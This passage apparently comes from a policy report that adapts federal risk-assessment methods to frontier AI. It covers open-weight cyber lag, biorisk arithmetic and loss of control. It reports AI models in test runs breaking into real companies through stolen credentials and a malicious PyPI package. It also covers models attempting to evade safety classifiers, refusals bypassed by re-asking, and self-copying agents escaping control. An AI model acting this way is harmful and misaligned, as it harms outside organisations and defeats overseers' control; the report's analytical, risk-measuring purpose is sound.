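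Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. It used an index that combines many measures of capability. AISI looked only at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, adds an earlier general estimate and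 a later one for cyber:

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The two cyber estimates from 2026 come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again. AISI's own series suggests that it narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but stressed that the strongest closed US models were still significantly more capable. A short lag can coincide with a large difference in ability. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points on its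 index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model with Astra's cyber capabilities would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions against this kind of forecast. Its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and Astra came after both.

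Price also affects who can use a capability. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. Attacks with a downloaded model don't always require a large budget either. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users in an update, and a victim had to click only once. One person with about $1,000 could therefore threaten any Firefox user still waiting for the update.

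A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. With a closed model, it can ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model. Once people have the weights, they can share copies, remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines where no one can monitor it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one of the few protections that remain after release, and AISI notes that users can often reverse it easily. V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The closest chemical comparison is a persistent pollutant, although a model doesn't become diluted as it spreads.

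Defenders can download the weights too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. An assessor should count the help that open weights give to both attackers and defenders, but nobody has measured which is greater.

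### Use inside the developer

People outside a company can be exposed to a model before its release. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into three outside organizations.

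The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must break into another machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was live because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to released models were off, although the models still had their safety training.

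No malicious user took part, and the three victims had little in common except bad luck and weak security:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software written in the Python language. Fifteen real systems ran it, including a security company's scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems.
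- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets when it couldn't reach the fictional one, and broke into one company's application through well-known flaws.

The second case is the most like pollution because the package affected whoever installed it, and Mythos 5 had no information about the security company. In the other two cases, the models found a particular organization and got into its systems by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Organizations with such flaws correspond to the committee's especially susceptible groups, and an analyst could estimate how many there are by surveying internet-facing systems.

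Anthropic's count of runs also makes it possible to calculate a rate. The three break-ins happened in six runs, four of them against the same company:

6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 4 per 100,000 runs, or about 1 in 23,500

AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its own test with live internet access, a rate about 1,900 times higher than Anthropic's. But AISI counted a broader set of such actions and used a single challenge, whereas Anthropic searched a large collection of different tests. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. An assessor should ask to see the same runs replayed with those safeguards on before entering that claim in the table.

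### When exposure changes overnight

Exposure to a frontier model can go from almost nothing to very large in a day, without any change in the model. A wrong network setting turned Anthropic's sealed exercises into live attacks. A product launch gives the general public access to a model that only a vetted group could use before, and a weight release lets a model that ran only on one company's servers run on any suitable machine in the world. Workers' exposure to benzene, by contrast, accumulates over years, so an employer who discovers high levels late can still prevent much of the harm.

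Developers can reverse some of these changes almost as fast. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review found suspicious transcripts. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then examined each type of work before restoring it. OpenAI acknowledged that these measures caused heavy costs and delays to its research.

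The committee left open whether assessors should use a single estimate of exposure or a distribution. For a frontier model, a separate estimate for each route and stage of release is more useful than an average over a year, which would hide the differences between them.

### Who holds the data

Outsiders can find out when a model launches, which plans include it and what it costs. They can also test downloadable (open-weight) models themselves, as AISI and CAISI did. But the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly hasn't covered open-weight models so far.

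Developers hold most of the data the table requires for closed models: the number of active accounts, how many agents have internet access, how often the filters block an attack, and which organizations have restricted access. They also hold the transcripts, which show what a model did and what it was reasoning about at the time. In July, Anthropic was discussing an outside review that would give METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, access to all the transcripts. As part of preparing its record, an agency would need to determine whether it could compel such access.

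Some of the data don't exist, because no one can count the private copies of a downloadable model or the people who use them for crime. Victims may not know what happened, so their reports don't fill this gap. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated to April, and the two organizations the company reached in July hadn't noticed anything. Counting entries in a public register can also understate the number of organizations affected. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers all three victims in one entry.

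### Monitoring after release

If an agency required the kind of monitoring Stevens suggested, the developer of a public or restricted service could report each month how many agent runs had outside access, how many attacks its safeguards stopped, and how many it found only afterward. It could also estimate how many attacks it missed by having testers secretly carry out simulated ones. If its monitors catch 80 of 100 simulated attacks and also catch 40 real ones, the true number of real attacks is probably closer to 50, or higher if real attackers hide better than the testers do.

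Detecting rare events requires very large samples. At Anthropic's rate of one break-in per 23,500 runs, a company that examined 10,000 randomly chosen runs would have about a 65 percent chance of finding none. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, it would need to examine about 70,000 runs. It would need still more if the break-ins clustered in one faulty test, as four of Anthropic's six did.

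For downloadable models, monitoring has to take place where attacks arrive. Hospitals, software libraries and security companies can record intrusions, but they often can't tell which model, if any, an attacker used. Detection can also come too late to prevent harm. PyPI's automatic defenses removed the Mythos 5 package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it.

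## Risk characterization: stating how large the risk is

In the last of the four steps, the assessor states how large the risk is. According to the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a later review of the method, the estimate can be in numbers or words, but it should come with a full discussion of the uncertainty. The council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) says that decision-makers and the public must be able to understand the result.

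An analyst can convert expert forecasts about epidemics into the units that federal agencies use for chemical risks. The same calculation can't be done for loss of control over an AI system, because some of the numbers it requires don't exist.

### From an epidemic to one person's risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey on computer worms, also surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3 percent. The median rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

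Counting 100,000 deaths per epidemic and a world population of 8.2 billion, the added risk is:

1.5% − 0.3% = 1.2 percentage points per year

0.012 × 100,000 deaths = 1,200 expected deaths per year

1,200 ÷ 8.2 billion people ≈ 1.5 per 10 million per year

1.5 per 10 million × 45 years ≈ 1 in 150,000

The 45 years are OSHA's assumed working life, so the result can be compared with the benzene figures. Federal agencies have no common benchmark for judging it. OSHA uses a benchmark near 1 in 1,000, the risk in Stevens's gasoline example. Some EPA programs, such as the one for cleaning up contaminated sites, consider lifetime cancer risks as low as 1 in 1,000,000, usually calculated over 70 years. Over that period, the epidemic risk is about 1 in 100,000.

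The added risk is far below OSHA's benchmark but ten times EPA's strictest one. An analyst who stopped here could call the risk either negligible or too high, depending on which agency's benchmark they chose.

### How far the answer moves

The survey asked about epidemics with *more* than 100,000 deaths, so the calculation uses the smallest epidemic that counts. If the average one killed a million people, the added risk over 45 years would be 1 in 15,000. The table also varies the added probability tenfold in each direction, and the death toll tenfold around one million:

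| Added probability per year | 100,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 points | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 1.2 points | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 12 points | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 150 |

The results run from below EPA's strictest benchmark to well above OSHA's. The table's assumptions are not extreme. GovAI's study of lone terrorists puts the deaths in an epidemic at 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million, which covers all three columns. Its author estimates that AI coaching in laboratory work and attack planning would raise the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. His 90 percent range for the higher figure extends to about 13 percent. The smaller rise, from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, is the median of the study's eleven reviewers. The author estimates about 12,000 additional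 deaths a year, the same as the table's central cell.

Forecasters disagree even about the risk without further AI progress. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028, one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was again 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, biological-risk experts gave a median probability of 1 percent for human extinction from an engineered pathogen, while the superforecasters' median was 0.01 percent.

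The median is a questionable input because calculating an expected number of deaths requires the mean probability, which a few high answers can pull far above the median. A quarter of the respondents to Parry and colleagues gave 1 percent or more, and another quarter gave between 0.3 and 1 percent. Even if everyone else had answered zero, the mean would be at least about 0.33 percent, and it could be several times higher. The assessor has to decide whether to give the outlying answers their full weight and defend that decision.

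Assessors must also choose which test result to believe. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 could match the top virologists on a written test, which most of the experts had not expected until after 2030. Anthropic reports a score of 0.59 for Claude Opus 5 on its version of the test, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. Under the experts' conditional forecast, taken literally, the risk is now 1.5 percent. But when Parry and colleagues told 65 of their respondents how little AI had helped novices in the laboratory trial, the median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. It rose to only 0.7 percent when respondents were asked to suppose that a new trial had found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The actual laboratory trial deserves more weight than the written test because what it measured is closer to making a virus, but the models it used are more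 than a year old.

Safeguards matter as much as any of these factors. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if developers also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. That adds only 0.1 percentage points to the baseline, which lowers the risk over 45 years to about 1 in 1.8 million. The lower estimate also required frontier models to be closed, which an assessor can't assume if open-weight models keep following closed ones by a few months.

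The result also depends on which population is counted. If all 1,200 expected deaths a year fell on the 340 million people in the United States, each American's added risk over 45 years would be about 1 in 6,300. An agency responsible for protecting Americans has to decide how much of a worldwide epidemic to count and estimate where it would be worst.

### What an average hides

A steady toll of 1,200 deaths a year and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people every 83 years pose about the same average annual risk to an individual, but they affect a country very differently. Hospitals can plan for the steady toll, but an epidemic may overwhelm them, causing patients with other conditions to die as well.

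The individual figure also makes the epidemic sound remote. If the annual probabilities stayed the same for 45 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 13 percent at the baseline and about 49 percent with the AI capability. An assessor could correctly describe the risk either as an added 1 in 150,000 per person or as a roughly even chance of an epidemic over a working life.

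Benchmarks for individual risk work best for limited groups. Among the roughly 35,000 employees whom the 1978 benzene rule would have protected, a risk of 1 in 1,000 means about 35 deaths over a 45-year career, or less than one a year. The same risk applied to everyone alive would mean 180,000 deaths a year. OSHA did not design its benchmark for worldwide hazards, and an agency that used it for one would be tolerating deaths on that scale.

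*Societal risk* avoids this problem by describing how often to expect events that kill at least a given number of people. GovAI's estimates allow a rough version. Suppose half of the epidemics kill 2.5 million people or more, and one in twenty kills at least 10 million:

| Size of epidemic | Without the AI capability | With it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100,000 deaths | Once in 700 years | Once in 100 years |
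| At least 2.5 million deaths | Once in 1,300 years | Once in 200 years |
| At least 10 million deaths | Once in 13,000 years | Once in 2,000 years |

The conversion is rough because GovAI's range describes uncertainty about the death toll, which may differ from the variation between epidemics. But a table like this lets an official set a stricter limit for larger disasters, which an average doesn't allow. Regulators of nuclear plants and rocket launches already use limits that apply to whole accidents, as the next section explains.

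### Total and marginal risk

The 1.2 points are a marginal risk, and the total risk is 1.5 percent. The two are close here because the forecasters attribute most of the total to AI, but they can be far apart for a single new model. In late 2025, a developer that released a model as good as o3 at virology could truthfully have said that the model added almost nothing to what people could already use, and the total risk would still have been 1.5 percent.

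If twelve models each add 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic, together they raise it from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, yet each developer can report a marginal risk of only 0.1 points. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this danger "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

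Measuring every model against a fixed date, such as the end of 2023, prevents this. But a careful company may then have to hold back a model while less careful competitors release equivalent ones. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so an old baseline gradually becomes outdated.

Frontier Model Forum members were using different baselines when the Forum compared their policies in June 2025. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model before safeguards. Meta asked whether a model enabled any outcome that existing tools, including other companies' models, did not. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable system without comparable protection, provided it could confirm that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Two companies could therefore test identical models and report different risks without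 either making a mistake.

*Benzene* requires a federal agency to find that the present risk is significant and that a change would lessen it. The agency would therefore need to estimate both the total risk from frontier models and how much of it a rule would remove. A rule that restricted one model might remove almost none if people could download a similar one, which is a reason to regulate the models as a class. OSHA took the same approach to benzene when it set one limit for every workplace under the rule, instead of asking how much each factory added to the nation's leukemia deaths.

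### Trying the same calculation for loss of control

Anthropic defines its main loss-of-control threat by three conditions. People rely heavily on an AI system, the system has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can pursue goals on its own while hiding what it does. Such a system might act in ways that irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. An assessor could try to estimate the risk like this:

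expected deaths per year = agent runs with sensitive access × share that act harmfully unasked × share that oversight misses × share of those that lead to catastrophe × deaths per catastrophe

| Entry | Available evidence | Is there a defensible number? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs per year | Developers' logs | Yes, if developers disclose it |
| Share that act harmfully unasked | About 1 in 23,500 runs in Anthropic's cyber tests; 1 in 12 in AISI's | Only for a stated setting |
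| Share that oversight misses | Tests with simulated attacks | Partly, because a model may hide better than the testers do |
| Share that lead to catastrophe | None | No |
| Deaths per catastrophe | None | No |

Data from ordinary use are starting to appear. While monitoring Opus 5 inside the company, Anthropic found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. Together they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored completions (individual model outputs). All were attempts to finish a user's task, and Anthropic saw no evasion of oversight. The figure is useful for the second row, but it counts events far less severe than a global catastrophe.

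The risk estimate depends heavily on the missing entries. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a billion agent runs a year, 1 in 10,000 produces a harmful action, and oversight misses a tenth of those actions, leaving 10,000 undetected. If one in a million undetected harmful actions leads to catastrophe, the annual probability of catastrophe is about 1 percent. If one in a billion does, it is 0.001 percent. No past event helps an assessor choose between these figures. The calculation also treats runs as independent, although copies of one model share its flaws and may fail together.

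Loss of control also has no baseline. No one could lose control of a frontier AI system before one existed, so all of the risk is marginal, and crime statistics can't provide a baseline as they did for ransomware.

### What a verbal characterization needs

An assessor who cannot put a number on a risk can still describe it in words. The National Research Council's definition permits this, and toxicologists did it long before they calculated cancer risks. In the early 1950s two FDA scientists, O. G. Fitzhugh and A. Lehman, proposed a way to set acceptable daily intakes for pesticide residues and food additives. They took the highest dose that had no observed effect in animals and divided it by 100, a factor of ten because people might be more sensitive than the animals and another ten because some people are more sensitive than others. As the National Research Council recounts, they claimed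 only a "reasonable certainty of no harm" and did not estimate a probability. Anyone could still check their result by looking up the animal study and repeating the division.

A verbal characterization of loss of control should be just as easy to check. It would name the catastrophe and describe the steps that lead to it. For each step, it would give the evidence, including measured rates and the settings they came from, or note that there is none. It would identify the safeguards that the conclusion relies on and report how often they failed in tests. The assessor should state in advance what would change the rating, such as a single confirmed case of a model disabling its own monitoring.

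System cards contain part of a risk characterization. Anthropic rates Opus 5's alignment risk, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's or users' intentions, as "very low" because the company had rated Fable 5 the same way, Opus 5 showed no new concerning traits, and its observed ability to act covertly did not weaken the company's confidence. This is mostly an argument by comparison, so it is only as reliable as the earlier rating. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the card for an earlier model, objects that some of the reassuring verdicts rest on comparisons or tests that the card's own findings put in doubt. It argues that the card's "very low" verdict is more confident than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

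The wording can also stay the same while the risk rises. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's rating of that model's risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview." A summary could easily drop the second half, which contains the warning. If Anthropic then rated a later model "low," a regulator would learn that the company was more worried, but not whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold, or whether the model had become more dangerous or the company less sure.

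Those differences are huge for a catastrophe. Suppose it would kill 10 million people. One person might reasonably call an annual probability of 1 in 1,000 "very low", while another might reserve the phrase for 1 in 1,000,000. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year at the first probability and 10 at the second. The threat Anthropic describes is even harder to convert into expected deaths, because the harm is an increase in the probability of a later catastrophe. The label therefore rates the probability that another probability will rise, and neither is quantified.

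Labels from different assessments don't share a scale either. For Opus 5, Anthropic calls the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible" with its safeguards in place. In its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) says that catastrophic risks from releasing the model "remain low given our current mitigations." Readers might infer that the company is more worried about weapons than about misalignment, but they can't tell from the words alone how much more, or whether either risk is acceptable.

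Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observe that regulators in other industries very rarely set limits in words such as "low." They also think AI risk estimates are too unreliable to determine decisions. As a compromise, they propose that companies state as a number how much risk is acceptable, use that number to help choose capability thresholds, and then make most decisions by testing capabilities. This is sensible for a company. An agency that has to find a significant risk can't avoid estimating the risk so easily, though *Benzene* doesn't require an exact estimate.

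### Signs of a bad characterization

An official who receives a finished assessment can look for several faults without redoing the work:

- **False precision.** A calculator gives the added epidemic risk as 1 in 151,852. The inputs justify, at most, "somewhere around 1 in 100,000, and possibly a hundred times higher."
- **A missing baseline.** "AI makes an epidemic five times as likely" could mean a rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent a year or from 0.005 to 0.025 percent. The first adds sixty times as much risk as the second.
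- **A median without a range.** A median of 0.3 percent looks like agreement until the reader learns that a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 percent or less.
- **Missing conditions.** The experts' estimate of 1.25 percent became 0.4 percent with safeguards, so a figure that doesn't say which safeguards it assumes is close to meaningless.
- **Choices that all point the same way.** Koessler and colleagues warn that a fixed limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. If an assessor has settled every open question in favor of release, or every one against it, the official should ask for the result with the opposite choices.

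## Federal methods for hazards that have no dose

Federal agencies assess the risks of reactor meltdowns, falling rockets, invasive insects and terrorist attacks, though none of these has a dose in the toxicologist's sense. An AI assessor can use the agencies' methods, but only where there is the kind of evidence about AI that each method requires.

### Organisms that multiply

*Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1993 review, examined whether the four steps could cover damage to nature as well as to human health. It compared them with six case studies from a 1991 workshop. The three on chemicals fitted most easily. A study of fishing on Georges Bank, off New England, also fitted well. Fishing effort replaced exposure, and models of how fish populations respond to fishing replaced the dose-response curve.

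Introducing foreign species looked like the exception. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews proposals to release foreign insects that attack pests. The National Academies cite a program that released 11 species of parasitic wasps against the alfalfa weevil, with estimated benefits 87 times the costs and no known side effects. But some introduced organisms have wiped out native species locally, especially on islands. Nobody could accurately predict the effects of a release, so assessors relied on informed judgment and limited data.

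The workshop's participants agreed that USDA's procedure was not risk assessment. The committee thought the procedure matched hazard identification, because USDA gathers evidence on whether a release would be hazardous and lets the release proceed if it finds no hazard. The National Academies suggested "safety assurance" as a more accurate name. According to the National Research Council, D. Warner North, a member of the 1983 committee, told the workshop that an assessment may stop after hazard identification. An AI assessor can therefore do useful work even when a hazard has no dose. But hazard identification alone isn't enough for an agency that must find a significant risk, as OSHA learned in *Benzene*.

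The National Academies divide the process by which foreign pests cause damage into three stages: entry, establishment and spread. A downloadable model goes through similar stages. A developer publishes the weights, people run the model on their own machines, and they pass on copies and modified versions. When USDA's reviewers assess an insect, they also consider any pests it carries and any unrelated organisms in the same shipment. For a model, an assessor would check for harmful behavior the model acquired in training and for malicious code that someone has hidden in the download.

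Weights don't reproduce by themselves, however. An AI agent that copied itself onto other machines would be much closer to an insect, and the number of copies at the start would matter less than how fast they multiplied. Suppose ten copies escape. In one case, each copy turns into an average of 1.2 copies a week, after subtracting those that people find and delete. In the other, it turns into 0.8:

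10 × 1.2²⁶ ≈ 1,100 copies after half a year

10 × 0.8²⁶ ≈ 0.03, so probably none

Starting with 20 copies would only double these results. The assessor therefore needs to know whether copies multiply faster than defenders remove them, which depends on the model's ability to obtain computing power and hide. Testers can measure those abilities in a sealed network. Estimating how an outbreak would spread across the real internet is harder, and ecologists had the same difficulty with introduced species. Researchers were modeling how introduced parasites affect their hosts, which the workshop group considered analogous to a dose-response relationship. But the National Academies found no method for estimating a new species' effects on a whole region.

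Governments can also control what enters without estimating the risk of each arrival. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Application of Decisionmaking Methods* (1993) contrasts "dirty lists", which ban named species, with "clean lists", which admit only named ones. The Federal Noxious Weed Act banned 93 listed weeds, while Hawaii admitted only animals and microorganisms on an approved list. A dirty list of AI models would always be out of date, because developers release new models often. A clean list would require a developer to pass specified tests before publishing weights. USDA can stop a proposed introduction at any step, but a regulator of open-weight models would have to finish every step before publication.

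### Multiplying the failures in a reactor

*Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates the risk of an accident by multiplying probabilities along chains of failures. Nuclear regulators worked without it for two decades, until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, explains that early regulators had no method for calculating how likely hypothetical accidents were and used cautious assumptions to set an upper limit on the harm from them.

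The main tool is an *event tree*, which starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. In an example with invented numbers, a reactor loses outside electricity once every 20 years. Its two backup generators both fail in 0.2 percent of those outages. In 20 percent of those failures, operators don't restore power in time and the core melts. The containment building, which is meant to hold in the radiation, fails in 10 percent of meltdowns.

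| What happens after the power loss | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| A generator starts | 0.05 × 0.998 | About 1 in 20 |
| Both generators fail, operators restore power | 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.8 | 1 in 12,500 |
| The core melts, containment holds | 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.2 × 0.9 | About 1 in 56,000 |
| The core melts, containment fails | 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 1 in 500,000 |

Together, the last two rows give a rate of one meltdown in 50,000 years. No reactor has run for that long, but engineers can observe how often generators fail to start and use the rates of such common events to calculate the rate of meltdowns.

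The calculation is accurate only if it accounts for failures that happen together. If each generator fails 2 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent. The tree uses 0.2 percent because it assumes that when one generator fails, the other fails 10 percent of the time, perhaps because the same flood reached both. An analyst who missed that connection would underestimate the risk of a meltdown by a factor of five. AI safeguards have the same weakness when a developer uses a model to monitor another copy of itself, since both copies may miss the same problem.

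After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to decide how safe a reactor should be. In 1980 its advisory committee proposed a trial goal of no more than one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years. The power loss in the example would use up a fifth of that allowance. The committee also proposed giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using a coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is applied as an exponent, an accident with 100,000 early deaths would count as a million deaths. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2000) notes that in 1998 the committee still recommended a limit of one in 10,000 reactor-years as a fundamental goal, but by then for core damage.

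The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets its objectives for reactor risk relative to other dangers. As the commission restates them, an average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 percent of their risk of death from all other accidents. The same percentage applies to cancer deaths from the plant's operation, compared with cancer deaths from all other causes. If 1 in 2,000 people die in accidents each year, the limit for prompt deaths is 1 in 2 million a year.

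Assuming 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the added epidemic risk calculated earlier was about 1 in 7 million per person per year, which would meet this limit. With a million deaths per epidemic, the risk would be about three times the limit. But the commission wrote the objective for people living near a plant. For a worldwide epidemic, a frequency goal like the one for fuel melts would avoid the problems with individual averages described earlier.

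Probabilistic risk assessment is becoming more important in nuclear licensing. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a voluntary licensing route for advanced reactors, and that this method is central to it. The commission still uses dose-response for radiation itself. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that in July the commission proposed loosening its radiation rules while keeping the linear dose-response model. Since a single power plant needs both methods, there is no reason to expect one method to cover every hazard of an AI model.

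### A limit on expected casualties

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial space launches. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) set a limit of 0.0001 expected public casualties per launch, or one death or serious injury per 10,000 launches. The limit covers the combined risk from falling debris, toxic releases and distant blast effects, each of which previously had its own limit of 0.00003. A separate rule limits the risk to any one person, generally to one in a million.

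If only failed launches can hurt anyone, a rocket's failure rate determines how much harm each failure may do:

0.0001 ÷ 4% = 0.0025 casualties per failure, or one in 400 failures

0.0001 ÷ 2% = 0.005 casualties per failure, or one in 200 failures

The Delta II rocket had failed in nine of 227 launches, or 4 percent, but analysts who accounted for its improvement over time estimated a failure rate below 2 percent. For a new rocket that has flown twice without failing, one standard formula gives a failure rate of 28 percent, with about a one-in-five chance that the true rate is at least twice that.

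The FAA concluded that the uncertainty justified only one significant figure, so an estimate of 0.000149 rounds down to 0.0001 and passes. ACTA, a company that does launch risk analysis, objected that this raised the real limit by half. The FAA answered that the difference was meaningless given the uncertainty. ACTA had a point about the limit, since rounding down favors the launch company. But the FAA's argument also applies to AI. If estimates for one rocket still differ by a factor of two with data from 227 launches, an AI risk estimate based on expert opinion shouldn't have two significant figures either.

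The FAA also had a great deal of experience to draw on. It adopted the limit after the Air Force and NASA did, and the Air Force had carried out more than 5,000 launches under the stricter limit before relaxing it. The FAA sometimes makes exceptions. Its *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* concerns a SpaceX request for some flights of its Starship rocket.

A cyber test in which the model might reach the internet is the part of AI development most like a launch. The developer controls the test, it has a beginning and an end, and it could harm outsiders if it goes wrong. An agency could limit the expected number of break-ins per run. At Anthropic, six of 141,006 runs had break-ins, or about 43 per million. If the limit were one per million, a developer would need about 3 million independent runs without a break-in to show with 95 percent confidence that it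 met the limit.

No rocket company could afford that many trial flights, but an AI developer might manage that many runs against a simulated internet. The difficulty is making the runs independent. Three million repetitions of one exercise would provide little evidence about the next exercise, and all of them could be misleading if the model recognized that it was being tested.

### Adapting the method to AI

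Reactor analysts know how often valves and generators fail, and a reactor's design changes little from year to year. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why frontier models offer neither advantage. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and developers change how a model makes decisions whenever they train it further or release a new version. Unlike a generator, a model may also look for ways around its safeguards, and so fail in a way that was not in the event tree.

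To adapt the method, the team proposes that assessors work systematically through a model's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and ask what harm each could lead to. Assessors then trace the steps from each feature to harm in society. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact values, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

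The best feature of this proposal is the written record, which lets a critic dispute a particular assumption instead of the whole assessment. Searching systematically for harms should also find some that SaferAI's misuse scenarios left out. The bands show the uncertainty but don't reduce it. If a harm requires four steps and the assessor knows the probability of each only to within a factor of ten, the combined range can span a factor of 10,000. Assessors could use such a range to decide which hazard to study first, but rarely to show that a risk exceeds a particular limit.

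Conventional event trees are more promising for the safeguards around a model than for the model itself. A network block, a permission system, a monitor and a shutdown procedure are separate components, and a developer can test each one thousands of times. The tree would start with an agent attempting something it shouldn't. It should also include human mistakes, such as the one that left Anthropic's exercises connected to the internet. Developers could use this tree to estimate how often an agent gets past the safeguards, but not to predict what it would do afterward.

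### Attackers who change their plans

In 2004 a presidential directive ordered regular assessments of biological threats. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first in 2006, ranking 28 disease-causing agents by the risk of a terrorist attack with each. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how DHS used an event tree. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as terrorists choosing a certain target, choosing a certain pathogen and managing to obtain it. Computer models then estimated the casualties.

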